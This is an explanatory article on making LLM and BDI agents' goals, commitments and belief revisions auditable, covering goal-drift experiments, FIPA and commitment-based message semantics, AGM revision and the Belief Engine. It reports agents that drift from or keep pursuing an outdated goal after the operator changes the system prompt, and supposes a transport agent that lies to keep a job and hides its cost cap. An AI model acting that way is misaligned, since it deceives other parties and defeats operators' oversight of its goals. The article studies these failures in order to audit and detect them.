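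3. It looks for an action that would achieve this goal, finds that asking would, and asks what time the user wants to eat.
4. The user says "After 7 pm". The system stores this as a constraint on the time, since the user hasn't named an exact one.

A form-like slot would show only `time = unfilled`. The plan-based record represents the missing time as something like `pgoal(system, knowref(system, Time^pgoal(user, reserve(vittorio, friday, Time))))`, where `pgoal` marks a persistent goal and `knowref` means knowing which value fits. This records the system's goal of knowing what time the user wants the reservation for, and keeps it separate from the user's goal of making the reservation.

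If the user asks why the system asked a question, the system can trace the question back to the missing time, then to the reservation and the user's request. This explanation uses the same entries that led to the question, so it is better evidence of why the system asked than a justification composed afterwards. *Back to the Future for Dialogue Research* (2018) argued that plan-based systems should be able to answer such "why" questions because a plan produces each utterance.

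The system can still misunderstand the user. Later in the patent's example, there are no tables after seven and the user replies, "how about 8 pm?" The system changes the stored constraint to "after 8 pm", although most people would mean at eight. If someone then asked why it was offering a table at nine, its answer would describe its plan accurately but misstate the user's request.

### Language-model agents that drift from their goals

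Few LLM agents have anything this explicit. Agiollo and Omicini support a warning by Ricci and colleagues about "eliminativism", a tendency among developers to treat beliefs, goals and intentions as unnecessary once a machine-learning model produces good behaviour. Their survey counts some LLM agents as BDI-like even though the designers never mention beliefs, because the text describing the agent's surroundings can serve as a belief base. Similarly, a goal in the prompt can be matched to a BDI goal. Intentions are harder to identify, because a simple LLM agent doesn't separately record the option it has chosen or the conditions for dropping it.

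*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) tested whether agents keep to the goals in such prompts over long tasks. The agents faced competing goals or had pursued another goal as a means to their main one. All of them drifted to some extent. The experiments suggested that one cause was that agents became more likely to continue patterns already in the context as it grew longer.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the stock-trading version of the test with newer models. The system prompt told each agent to maximize profit, while simulated stakeholders sent messages pressing it to reduce emissions. When an agent has invested its whole budget, its drift score is the share of the money in stocks that serve the wrong goal, from 0 to 1. Over 30 steps and ten runs per model, GPT-4o-mini drifted, but the seven newer models and variants stayed at or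 very close to zero.

The newer agents did worse when they took over from a weaker one. Menon and colleagues had them continue for ten steps from a transcript in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted from its goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently kept to the right goal. All the takeovers used the same GPT-4o-mini run, the models date from 2025 or earlier, and a second simulation, of an emergency-room queue, suggested that the effect depends heavily on the setting. Still, the result matters for systems in which one agent hands an unfinished conversation to another.

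Menon and colleagues found that choosing models that put the system prompt above later instructions is not a reliable way to avoid inherited drift. When a user message directly contradicted the system prompt, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any model except the two GPT-5 models, yet it still inherited drift. A clearer prompt helped in some cases. GPT-5-mini kept fully to its goal only when the prompt stated that the budget included stocks it already held.

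Those existing stocks were a problem in another test, where the agents had to reduce emissions for a set period and then return to maximizing profit. GPT-4o-mini ran for that period and ten more steps, and then newer models took over. Most of the newer models named the right goal and put new money into profitable stocks, but failed to sell the environmental ones. The transport agent would make the same mistake if it gave up the northern route but left the van booked for it. If each holding or booking were linked to the intention behind it, a program could find the leftovers by searching for entries whose intention had been dropped.

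Menon and colleagues also let an agent pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed the goal in its system prompt to emissions without sending a message to announce the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning in most runs. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. An operator checking those two agents' prompts would have seen the new goal while the agents were still pursuing the old one.

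## Deciding what a message changes

Suppose a transport agent tells a depot agent, "The north bridge is open." The depot agent could store that the bridge is open, that the transport agent believes it is open, or only that the transport agent has claimed so. The record of the claim will still be correct even if the bridge turns out to have been closed. The transport agent may also need a new entry, because other agents can now hold it to what it said.

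Most designers of agent languages start from speech act theory, in which the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle treated speaking as a kind of action. Each message has content and a type, such as informing or requesting, and the language defines what each type does. Some languages define this in terms of the sender's and receiver's private beliefs and intentions, and others in terms of the sender's public commitments.

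### Defining messages by private attitudes

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, an association of companies and universities, published a widely known standard of the private kind. Its library of message types, FIPA (2002), gives each of 22 types a precondition for sending it and an intended effect. For "inform" they are:

`Precondition: B_i φ ∧ ¬B_i(Bif_j φ ∨ Uif_j φ)`

`Intended effect: B_j φ`

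Here i is the sender, j is the receiver and φ is the content. `B_i φ` means that i believes φ. `Bif_j φ` means that j believes φ or believes its negation, and `Uif_j φ` means that j leans one way without being sure. The transport agent may therefore inform the depot agent that the bridge is open if it believes that the bridge is open and doesn't believe that the depot agent already has a view on the matter. It doesn't have to find out what the depot agent thinks first. The message is meant to make the depot agent believe that the bridge is open.

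If the transport agent has already read the depot agent's message about the closure notice, it should use a different message type. An agent sends "disconfirm" when it believes that something is false and thinks that the receiver believes it or leans towards it, so the transport agent would disconfirm that the bridge is closed. If it thought that the depot agent was unsure but leaned towards "open", it would send "confirm". An inspector can therefore tell from the type what the sender thought the receiver believed, provided the sender followed the rules.

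The sincerity condition `B_i φ` means that an agent following the standard never asserts what it doesn't believe. FIPA acknowledges in a footnote that an agent might not want to be sincere, for example to protect confidential information, but doesn't cover such cases. An agent can still keep a secret without lying. If the clinic agent asks whether there is a limit on the cost, the transport agent can reply "refuse". It would violate the sincerity condition only if it denied having a limit.

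Given this assumption, the depot agent can draw conclusions from the message itself. The standard entitles it to believe that the sender met the lasting preconditions and intends the effect. It could store:

`bel(transport, open(north_bridge))`

`intend(transport, bel(depot, open(north_bridge)))`

The message alone does not entitle the receiving agent to store `open(north_bridge)`. Whether the agent does so depends on its rules for revising beliefs and how far it trusts the transport agent to be sincere and reliable.

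KQML, the message format used in ChatBDI, long lacked a formal meaning. Labrou and Finin supply one in *Semantics and Conversations for an Agent Communication Language*. Their "tell" also requires sincerity, but its final state is only `KNOW(B, BEL(A, X))`, meaning that the receiver B knows that the sender A believes the content X. The sender must also know that the receiver wants the information, so the transport agent couldn't volunteer the news, though it could under FIPA's rules.

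### Defining messages by public commitments

Commitment stores come from the study of argument. The philosopher Charles Hamblin introduced them in his 1970 book *Fallacies* as part of what he called a dialectical system. *Wittgenstein's Influence On Hamblin's Concept Of 'Dialectical'* (2010) quotes his definition of such a system as a regulated dialogue whose participants speak in turn under a set of rules. Each participant has a store of statements that grows and shrinks with the moves they make. A speaker becomes committed to a statement by making it, agreeing to it, or making or agreeing to others from which it clearly follows, even if they don't believe it. *Abstract Models for Dialogue Protocols* compares a dialogue to a scoreboard and connects this work with that of the philosophers Lewis and Stalnaker, who emphasized the public side of conversation.

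Let p be "the north bridge is open" and q be "a nurse drove over it at eight". Under simple rules in Hamblin's style, an exchange between the two agents changes their stores as follows.

| Move | Transport agent's store | Depot agent's store |
|---|---|---|
| Transport agent asserts p | p | Empty |
| Depot agent challenges: "Why p?" | p, with a reason owed | Empty |
| Transport agent gives a reason: "Because q" | p; q; if q then p | Empty |
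| Depot agent accepts q but denies that it shows p | p; q; if q then p | q; not (if q then p) |
| Transport agent retracts p and "if q then p" | q | q; not (if q then p) |

The challenge only obliges the transport agent to give a reason or back down. It doesn't commit the depot agent to the bridge being closed. When the transport agent answers "because q", it commits itself to q and to "if q then p", meaning that q is a good reason for p. If it later retracted p and the program deleted only p, the agent would still be bound to p, which follows from the other two commitments.

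FIPA has no message type for retracting an assertion, but it does have "cancel", which an agent uses to disconfirm that it still intends another agent to do something. A designer could build a retraction the same way, with the sender disconfirming that it still believes p. Disconfirming p itself would tell the receiver that p is false, when the transport agent may just no longer know whether the bridge is open.

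Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe developed Hamblin's idea in *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995). They distinguish assertions, which a speaker must defend if challenged, from concessions, which the other side may use in argument but the speaker needn't defend. Both stores in the table end up containing q, but only the transport agent would have to support the nurse's story if the clinic agent questioned it. The record must therefore show whether an agent asserted or conceded each entry.

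Walton and Krabbe also classify dialogues by their purpose, because a participant should be freer to retract in some kinds than in others. *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (Shaheen, Budzynska and Sierra, 2025) draws on this classification to separate inquiry, which tries to prove or disprove a hypothesis, from deliberation, which decides on an action. The agents are inquiring when they discuss whether the bridge is open, and deliberating when they choose a road.

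Shaheen and colleagues designed their game for medical experts, who may be people or programs. Participants can ask "why" in three ways, requesting a justification of something they dispute, an explanation of something they already accept, or a clarification of a term. A depot agent that asks the transport agent to explain why the bridge is open is treating it as open, so a designer could record a concession. Users can later follow these questions and answers to see how the group reached a recommendation, but the trace includes only the reasoning the participants chose to reveal.

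In the table's exchange, the depot agent also announces what it accepts, which people often don't do. Walker (1992), in *Redundancy in Collaborative Dialogue*, studied calls to a radio programme on personal finance and found that speakers often had to infer acceptance from what the other person said next. She separates acceptance from understanding. A caller who repeats the host's answer shows that he heard it, and one who paraphrases it gives better evidence that he understood it, but either may still disagree. Because cooperative speakers raise disagreements as soon as they notice them, Walker treats the lack of an objection as weak evidence of acceptance, which later evidence can overturn.

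One of Hamblin's own games has a similar rule, under which a statement also enters the hearer's store unless the hearer objects. That seems risky for software agents, since silence may only mean that a message is still queued. Requiring an acknowledgement, or at least marking the entry as presumed, would be safer. FIPA's "inform" is a poor fit for an acknowledgement that repeats the content, because the agent repeating it would know that the other agent already believes it.

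### Commitments between software agents

In *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, Singh adapts commitments to systems whose agents come from different designers and serve different interests. He writes a commitment as `C(x, y, G, p)`, where x is the debtor who makes it, y is the creditor who receives it, and G is the group in which they interact. He borrows the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's idea that a speaker implicitly claims to be accurate, sincere and justified, so the transport agent's message creates three commitments.

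| Claim | Owed to | What the transport agent commits itself to |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Depot agent | The bridge is open |
| Sincerity | Depot agent | It believes that the bridge is open |
| Justification | The group | It has reason to know, so that if it says the bridge is open, it is |

The transport agent takes these on by sending the message, whatever it intended. Singh gives the example of an auction, where raising a hand counts as a bid even if the person didn't mean to bid. His scheme also covers promises, so "I will deliver by noon" gives the transport agent a commitment to the clinic agent about what will happen. An agent can cancel or break a commitment, but further commitments, which Singh calls metacommitments, typically limit when it may do so or determine what it then owes. For example, the group could require a carrier that cancels to find a replacement.

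### Checking a condition on a private belief

Suppose the clinic's manager wants to know whether the transport agent followed FIPA's rules when it sent the message. She has to find out whether the agent believed the bridge was open. Singh objects that nobody can verify this without knowing how the agent is built inside, and outsiders usually don't have that access in an open system. He adds that even someone who knew the construction in detail couldn't pick out a unique set of beliefs under current theories.

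FIPA's document allows for software like the old stock-control program, since the goals and intentions of a simple Java or database agent may be implicit in its programming assumptions. An auditor who opened such a program might find no recorded goal or intention to compare with the message.

Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, describes this as a problem of conformance testing, which means determining whether a program follows a language's meaning whenever it uses that language. Checking that messages have the right format is trivial. The condition "the sender believes φ" could serve as a specification for ordinary program verification, but researchers didn't know how to attribute FIPA-style beliefs to programs in general. Wooldridge (2000), in *Semantic Issues in the Verification of Agent Communication Languages*, requires that an independent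 observer be able to determine whether an agent conforms.

Software that uses FIPA's message types may not check their meanings. The *Jade Semantics Add-on Programmer's guide* explains that JADE, a platform for building agents, didn't explicitly take those meanings into account. The add-on makes some basic checks, for example that the content of an "inform" message is a statement, not an action. Without such checks, "inform" in a log is only a label that some code attached. If ChatBDI's language model misclassified a message, a commitment store built from such labels would contain that error too.

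Wooldridge offers an alternative based on the program's states. In his language, an agent may inform another of φ only if it knows φ, meaning that φ is true in every system state where the agent's memory and position in its program are the same as they are now. This makes verification feasible in principle, and Wooldridge demonstrates it on a simple system, but the condition is much stricter than belief. If the nurse could have been mistaken, the transport agent's memory would be the same whether the bridge was open or closed, so it couldn't properly inform anyone that the bridge was open. It could inform them only that the clinic agent had reported it open.

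Huget and Wooldridge (2004) show how to verify agents by model checking, which automatically tests whether a system with finitely many states satisfies a specification. They use a version of MABLE, a BDI language, that lets designers define the preconditions and postconditions of each message type. For AgentSpeak agents, the definition of belief from Vieira and colleagues lets an auditor with access look for the entry directly. All these methods require the program or its stored data, so they don't help the clinic's manager if the transport agent's owner refuses to open either one.

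### A liar can keep to the public rules

The manager can check a commitment store from the messages alone by applying the rules to each move in turn. But suppose the transport agent has read the closure notice and believes it. It doesn't want to lose the job to another carrier, so it says that the bridge is open. When the depot agent challenges this claim, the transport agent cites the nurse, and when the argument goes badly, it retracts the claim. Every move obeys the rules that produced the table of stores, and the stores are the same as if the transport agent had believed what it said.

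Singh's scheme requires more because it includes commitments to accuracy and sincerity. The outcome depends on both the agent's belief and the state of the bridge.

| Transport agent believes | Bridge is actually | FIPA's sincerity condition | Singh's accuracy commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Open | Met | Kept |
| Open | Closed | Met | Broken |
| Closed | Closed | Not met | Broken |
| Closed | Open | Not met | Kept |

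If the van meets a barrier and the manager can establish that the bridge was already closed at five past nine, she can show that the transport agent broke its commitment to accuracy. But she can't tell whether it lied or made a mistake. If the bridge was open, she has no reason to suspect the agent, even if it lied.

The sincerity commitment would separate these cases, but Singh accepts that others may be unable to detect when an agent breaks it. One way he mentions to infer what an agent believes is to look for contradictory statements made at about the same time. If the transport agent had told its owner a minute earlier that the bridge was closed and that it needed 160 euros for the southern road, the two messages together would be strong evidence of a lie, but the depot agent would have seen only one of them.

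How much this matters depends on what the record is for. To get compensation for a wasted morning, the depot's owner may only need to show that the transport agent made a false claim and had taken responsibility for its truth. Someone deciding whether to use the agent again would have more reason to care whether it lied.

### Choosing a private record, a public one or both

A public record lets an auditor find out who asserted that the bridge was open, who disputed it, what reason the transport agent gave, and when it withdrew the claim. This works even for an LLM agent with no stored beliefs, if a program can accurately turn its messages into entries. A private record lets the auditor find out what the agent had stored when it spoke and where that entry came from, but the auditor needs the owner's permission and some evidence that the agent uses the record.

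A public record suits cases where the agents have different owners and any dispute is likely to be about who said what. If one team runs all the agents and they have no reason to mislead one another, a private record is more useful for finding out why a delivery failed. Both are worth keeping when an agent could gain by misleading the others, or when somebody will need to tell a lie from a mistake. The transport agent has a reason to mislead the others, since it has a cap to hide and wants to keep the job. Its owner might agree to open the private record only to an auditor whom both sides trust.

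With both records, the entries for the message might be:

`commit(transport, depot, open(north_bridge))[msg(17), time(0905)]`

`open(north_bridge)[source(clinic), time(0900)]`

A program can then list every assertion for which the sender had no matching private belief at the time. The times are essential because the agent may have changed its mind since. The list gives the auditor a manageable number of cases to look into, but it doesn't prove that any of them is a lie. The agent may have been guessing, or the program that fills the private record may have missed a message.

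The designer should not let a change in an agent's commitments automatically change its beliefs. If the depot agent concedes for the sake of argument that the nurse crossed at eight, it shouldn't start planning deliveries on that basis. A change of belief should not automatically cancel a commitment either. When the van reaches the barrier at half past ten, the transport agent's private entry changes to "closed", but its earlier assertion to the depot agent still stands, and the depot agent may be loading a second van for the same road. The designer can prevent this by requiring an agent that stops believing something it has asserted to retract it to everyone it told.

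## Revising beliefs so that each change can be traced

When the van reaches the barrier at half past ten, the transport agent learns that the north bridge is closed. Deleting `open(north_bridge)` isn't enough, because the agent had inferred that entry from three other beliefs:

- a nurse drove across the bridge at eight
- a bridge that a car can cross is open to vans
- nothing has changed at the bridge since eight.

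If the agent keeps all three, it can infer again that the bridge is open. It has to give up at least one, but logic doesn't determine which, because removing any one makes the rest consistent with the barrier. The choice affects how the agent should treat later messages. If it stops believing that the nurse made the trip, it has a reason to distrust the clinic agent. If it decides that the bridge changed after eight, it can keep trusting the clinic agent but should ask for more recent news. If it concludes that the bridge is closed only to vans, reports from car drivers are of little use to it.

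### The AGM account of revision

The dominant theory of belief revision is called AGM after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It represents an agent's beliefs as a belief set, K, which contains every logical consequence of the sentences in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes three operations on such a set.

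| Operation | Written | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion | `K + p` | Adds p and its consequences, and removes nothing |
| Contraction | `K ÷ p` | Removes p, and enough other beliefs that p no longer follows |
| Revision | `K * p` | Adds p, and removes whatever would make the result inconsistent |

The philosopher Isaac Levi showed how to build revision from contraction and expansion: `K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p`. To accept that the bridge is closed, the transport agent first removes enough beliefs that "the bridge is open" no longer follows, then adds "the bridge is closed".

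The choice between the three beliefs happens during contraction. In AGM, remainders are the largest parts of the agent's beliefs from which "open" doesn't follow. If the agent starts from just the three beliefs above, there are three remainders, each containing two of the beliefs. A selection function picks the best remainder, or several if they tie, and the agent keeps only the beliefs common to all the selected remainders. The agent loses one belief if the function picks a single remainder, but all three if the remainders all tie, because no belief appears in every remainder.

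Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by epistemic entrenchment, meaning how useful each one is in inquiry or deliberation, and giving up the least entrenched first. General laws usually outrank single facts because they explain more. The transport agent's designer might rank "nothing has changed since eight" lowest, because the agent assumed it without a report. The agent would then drop that assumption and keep its belief in the nurse's trip.

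AGM doesn't supply the ranking. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026), a survey of research on belief change, criticizes the theory for giving limited guidance on how to obtain such preferences from users, data or experts. If someone will have to inspect the agent, the designer should store the ranking with the beliefs, because the same message can change the same beliefs in different ways under different rankings.

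The theory also lists conditions that any rational revision should meet. One of them, vacuity, requires that if new information doesn't contradict what an agent believes, the agent adds it without dropping any existing beliefs. An auditor can check a log for violations of this condition. If the transport agent discarded beliefs after a message that didn't contradict them, the auditor should investigate.

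Another condition, success, requires the agent to accept whatever it has just learned. That suits the sight of a barrier, but it works badly in a dialogue. If the depot agent and the clinic agent keep contradicting each other, the transport agent will believe whichever wrote last. The Encyclopedia describes several kinds of revision that allow an agent to refuse:

- In semi-revision, the agent accepts a contradictory message only if it has more epistemic value than the beliefs it contradicts.
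- Makinson's screened revision protects a set of core beliefs and rejects anything inconsistent with them. A designer could protect the driver's own sight of the barrier, but would have to let the protection expire, or the agent could never learn that the bridge had reopened.
- With selective revision, the agent can accept part of a message. Told that the bridge is closed and will stay closed all week, it might store only the closure.

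The most disputed condition is recovery. It requires that if an agent gives up a belief and then adds it back, it regains everything it lost. In one of the Encyclopedia's counterexamples, a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend then explains that the book is a novel, so the reader stops believing that Cleopatra had any children. Later the reader learns from a reliable source that she did have a child. Under recovery, the reader would again believe that she had both a son and a daughter, although the novel is the only source for either. In an agent's record, these beliefs would reappear without a good source to support them.

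A closed belief set also hides which beliefs support which. The Encyclopedia gives an example in which Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds these beliefs independently, while Bob derives the second from the first and his belief that Ms Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. When they learn that the party won't support it, Abe still expects her to vote for it, but Bob now expects her not to. Their closed belief sets were identical before the news, so an inspector who read only those sets could not have predicted the difference.

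Belief bases deal with this by storing only the beliefs that an agent holds independently. The agent derives its other beliefs from these, and loses a derived belief when its support is removed. Partial meet contraction, the procedure with remainders described above, also works on bases, but recovery no longer holds. A belief base is much closer to an AgentSpeak belief store, which is finite and doesn't contain every consequence of its entries.

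Almeida and Casals point out that AGM's original conditions don't constrain how one revision should depend on earlier ones. Many later methods keep some information about how the agent reached its present beliefs, but not enough to restore an earlier state, so an inspector who wants to do that needs a complete history. AGM also describes a single agent, whereas a dialogue has several. *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)* (2026) generalizes the conditions to several agents, and its version of vacuity lets other agents change their beliefs about an agent's beliefs when that agent revises them.

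### Storing the reasons for each belief

Programmers had a way to follow the effects of a revision before AGM existed. In 1979 the computer scientist Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, which stores each belief with a justification, a record of what the belief rests on. When a belief loses its last justification, the program stops treating it as true and checks everything that rested on it. For the transport agent, the stored justifications might look like this.

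| Belief | Justification | At 9:00 | At 10:30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse crossed at eight | Clinic agent's message | Held | Held |
| A bridge that a car can cross is open to vans | Designer's rule | Held | Held |
| Nothing has changed since eight | No report of a change | Held | Dropped |
| The north bridge is open | The three beliefs above | Held | Dropped |
| The northern trip will cost 90 euros | The north bridge is open | Held | Dropped |

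The agent assumes that nothing has changed because it has no report of a change. The barrier removes that justification, and the program follows the links to the bridge's status and then to the cost of the trip, without having to work out again which entries concern bridges. A belief with a second justification would survive. Suppose the agent instead stopped believing that the nurse had made the trip, after inferring from her arrival that the clinic had staff on duty. It could still believe that the clinic had staff on duty if the clinic's order also supported that belief.

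Justifications show which beliefs could be at fault, but they don't settle which one to blame. In later terminology, the three beliefs form a kernel, a minimal set that implies the unwanted conclusion, and the agent must remove at least one member of every kernel. A ranking can make that choice, and the justifications then determine what else has to go. A designer who wants traceable revisions therefore needs both, along with a log entry for each revision, such as:

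`revise(open(north_bridge), ~open(north_bridge))[observed(barrier), time(1030), dropped(unchanged_since(0800)), rule(assumptions_first)]`

The clinic's manager could see from this record what the agent believed before, what made it revise that belief, and why it still trusts the clinic agent. If a language model writes the justifications, she would also need evidence that they match the agent's actual reasons.

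Truth maintenance works best when each reason either supports a conclusion or doesn't. Before the van set off, the transport agent had a nurse's report and an old notice but could not inspect the bridge. In such a case, a designer may want the agent to favor one conclusion and become less confident in it as objections arrive.

### Weighing arguments with the Belief Engine

*Belief Engine* (Yang, Flechtner and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for simulating public deliberation, in which LLM agents debate a proposition, such as whether to introduce compulsory voting. In a transcript, an agent may seem to become more moderate because it accepted an argument, started to echo its opponent, or was given a different prompt. The system keeps a running balance of arguments and computes the agent's position outside the language model, so researchers can trace each change in position to particular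 arguments.

For each incoming message, it goes through five steps.

1. Extract. A separate language model breaks the message into claims and labels each one as for or against the proposition. Anecdotes and rhetorical questions count if they are meant to persuade.
2. Judge. Each claim gets a strength between 0 and 1, either from a language model or from a smaller model trained on people's ratings of argument quality. If a claim closely resembles an active one on the same side, only the stronger of the two stays active.
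3. Store. The program keeps each claim with its direction, strength, source and a flag for whether it is active. Archived claims remain readable but no longer count.
4. Update. A fixed formula turns the active claims into a stance, S, from -1 (fully against) to +1 (fully in favour).
5. Reply. The language model receives the stance as an instruction about how strongly to argue, together with recent messages and the strongest active arguments from both sides. It can't alter the stance directly.

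The formula has two parts:

`L = sum of p ln(1 + s g)`

`S = 2/(1 + exp(-L)) - 1`

Here p is +1 for an argument in favour and -1 for one against, and s is the argument's strength. The weight g is the prior anchoring weight for arguments the agent had at the start, and the evidence uptake weight for arguments it meets during the debate. A high anchoring weight makes an agent stubborn, and a high uptake weight makes it easier to persuade.

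Suppose the proposition is that the north bridge is open. The transport agent starts with two supporting reasons with strengths 0.8 and 0.6, at a prior weight of 0.7. They contribute ln(1.56) = 0.445 and ln(1.42) = 0.351, so L is 0.795 and S is 0.378. The depot agent then sends a contrary report of strength 0.9.

| Arguments counted | L | S |
|---|---|---|
| Two supporting reasons | 0.795 | 0.378 |
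| The same, and the contrary report at uptake 0.4 | 0.488 | 0.239 |
| The same, and the contrary report at uptake 1.0 | 0.153 | 0.077 |
| The same, and the contrary report counted twice at uptake 0.4 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

Because L is a sum, an inspector can see how much each argument contributed. At uptake 0.4, the contrary report subtracts 0.307. If the depot agent withdraws the report, the program can remove that term and return L to 0.378. The order in which the arguments arrived does not affect the total.

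The formula resembles the Bayesian calculation for the bridge's status, but it limits how far one argument can move the odds. L is the logarithm of the odds, so each supporting argument multiplies the odds by `1 + s g` and each opposing one divides them by the same amount. At uptake 1.0, the highest that Yang and colleagues tested, even an argument of maximum strength can only double or halve the odds, whereas the clinic agent's message multiplied them by nine in the Bayesian example. If the transport agent in the table treated the sight of the barrier as one argument of strength 1.0, it would end at 0.051, still leaning slightly towards "open". This limit may suit a debate about voting, in which no one argument should be decisive, but for a bridge the designer should let a direct observation override the balance.

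The strengths measure how highly people rate an argument, not how likely a report is to be true, and Yang and colleagues don't claim that S is a calibrated probability. A stance also leaves out trust in particular speakers and partial agreement on sub-issues, so two agents can have the same S for different reasons.

### What the tests of the Belief Engine found

The stance would be of little use if it didn't affect the language model's replies. Yang and colleagues assigned 21 different stances on each of ten propositions, generated three replies for each combination, and had another language model score the 630 replies without access to the assigned stances. The average scores correlated closely with the assigned stances (0.959), although the replies were slightly less extreme than the stances assigned. No people judged the replies, so the result shows agreement between two language models.

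The two weights also changed the agents' behaviour in the intended direction. In 15-round debates about compulsory voting, agents began at about +0.93 and faced a fixed series of counter-arguments. Agents based on GPT-4o-mini finished at +0.81 with an uptake of 0.2 and at -0.49 with an uptake of 1.0. With two other models, the high-uptake agents finished almost completely opposed. Stronger anchoring made agents shift less.

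Yang and colleagues compared the engine with ordinary prompting in 150 debates on five topics between agents that started at +0.75 and -0.75. One alternative prompted agents to reconsider their stance after each message, and the other also let them retrieve stored arguments. A language model scored the final positions without being shown which method had produced each reply. The average gap between those positions was 0.53 with the Belief Engine, 1.12 with prompting alone and 1.02 with prompting and retrieval.

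The researchers chose the uptake weight, and a different weight would presumably have produced a different gap, so the smaller gap should not be read as better reasoning. They also warn that five topics provide limited evidence of a general difference. A strict test that treats each topic as one observation gives p = 0.0625. The comparison is more useful as evidence about what can be inspected, because the prompted agents changed their positions without recording which arguments had influenced them and by how much.

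The first two steps, extracting arguments and assigning their strengths, matter as much as the formula. On 100 inputs that each contained one clear argument, the extractor found an argument in 97 and got its direction right in 94 of those. Strengths from the trained model had a correlation of 0.72 with people's ratings, although those ratings came from the same family of data as the model's training set. For strengths assigned by a language model, the correlation was only 0.089. A designer who lets a language model choose the strengths can therefore still trace each belief change exactly, but the strengths behind it will have little relation to people's ratings.

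Yang and colleagues also tested whether the rule could reproduce how people change their minds. They used DEBATE, a dataset of online discussions in which Americans privately reported their opinions before and after talking in groups of four. For 2,495 participants, they started the engine at the person's first opinion, fed it the arguments the person had received, and compared the result with the final opinion. The typical error (root mean squared, on the scale from -1 to 1) was 0.466. Predicting that nobody would change gave an error of 0.489, so the engine reduced the error by about 5%.

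The results look much better when participants are divided by how they responded.

| Group | People | Error if nobody changes | Belief Engine error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2,495 | 0.489 | 0.466 |
| Moved with the extracted evidence | 542 | 0.718 | 0.395 |
| Moved against it | 400 | 0.737 | 0.662 |
| Did not move | 1,379 | 0.000 | 0.006 |

The remaining 174 people moved after hearing weak or mixed evidence. Each group in the table has its own uptake and anchoring weights, and the researchers assigned people to groups by their final opinions. Choosing the right weights for a new participant would require knowing their final opinion, so the weights can't be used to predict it. Yang and colleagues therefore use the groups for diagnosis. The high-uptake setting fits people who followed the arguments, while a poor fit suggests that something the extractor didn't capture was influencing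 them. The fit was often poor, since 400 of the 942 people who moved after hearing evidence that leaned clearly one way moved against it.

Another analysis of the same data searched for pairs of settings that would take a participant to the same final stance from the same evidence. It found a match for 958 of 2,441 participants, and for 869 of them the two paths differed by at least 0.20 along the way. An inspector who has only the final stance can't tell whether an agent's stance changed a little or a lot, so the record needs the whole path and the settings.

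Yang and colleagues state that the stance follows a rule that researchers chose and imposed on the language model. Their tests therefore support claims about controlling and auditing that stance, but not about how a language model would form opinions on its own or what it represents internally while it argues as instructed.

### When the same report arrives twice

Counting the depot agent's report twice at uptake 0.4 lowers the stance from 0.239 to 0.090. Counting it a third time lowers the stance to -0.063, so the agent leans towards "closed" without having learned anything new. Two copies have nearly the same effect as one report at uptake 1.0. Someone who sees only the final number might conclude that the agent was open-minded when it had counted the same report twice.

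An agent can easily count the same evidence twice by accident. For example, the depot agent might send the notice to the transport agent and the clinic agent, and the clinic agent might then forward it to the transport agent. The transport agent now has messages from two senders that rest on one piece of evidence. A truth maintenance system will also treat the two messages as separate justifications unless each shows where the news came from.

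The Belief Engine's check for similar claims is meant to prevent this. When Yang and colleagues repeated equivalent evidence three or five times with the check switched on, the stance didn't change. They describe this as a controlled test, not a measure of how well the system recognizes duplicates in general. In a separate replay of natural dialogue, switching the check off slightly improved the fit to people's opinions, perhaps because people are swayed by repetition or because the check discards distinct arguments.

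The check compares the meanings of claims, which doesn't reliably show whether their evidence is independent. If two nurses crossed the bridge separately and both reported it open, the engine could archive one of their nearly identical claims, although the second nurse's report adds support. The engine could also count "the council has shut the bridge" and "there are roadworks on the northern route" separately, even if both came from the same notice.

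Splitting a message into too many claims can have a similar effect to repeating it. In the extraction test, the system split 20 of the 100 single arguments into several claims. If it split the depot agent's report into three claims, each of strength 0.9, and failed to merge them, the transport agent would reach the same -0.063 as if it had received the report three times. In another set of debates, extracting separate claims instead of storing each message whole reduced the final gap between opponents by 1.086. The extractor produced an average of 6.34 claims per message, so the gap may have shrunk because agents had more items to count. Yang and colleagues don't separate this from the effect of the format.

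An auditor should also check that the stored stance follows from the active claims. Yang and colleagues ran the debates that varied uptake and anchoring on an older version of the engine, in which archiving a claim didn't undo its effect on the stance. When a stronger claim replaced a weaker one, the program updated the claims' flags but not the stance total, so the final list of active claims can't generally explain the stances in those debates. The current version recalculates the total from the active claims, and an auditor can do the same.

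### Checking a change before it enters the record

The Belief Engine makes it possible to find a bad update afterwards. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, propose catching it before the agent stores it. Their Explicit Belief Multi-Agent System (EB-MAS) keeps beliefs in a graph, and each belief has five parts:

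- its strength
- the agent's uncertainty about it
- a trace of the evidence for it
- the reliability of the source
- a vulnerability score, for how susceptible the belief is to manipulation.

A language model reads each message and proposes a change. A separate component, which Li and colleagues call a cognitive firewall, then compares the evidence for the change with signs of pressure, such as urgency, appeals to authority or unsupported repetition. Their prototype combines scores for direct evidence (e) and source reliability (s) into a quality score, `q = αe + βs`, where α and β add up to 1 and α is larger. The mismatch is `m = (1 - q) × r`, where r is either the score for pressure in the message or the score for signs of coordination between senders, whichever is higher.

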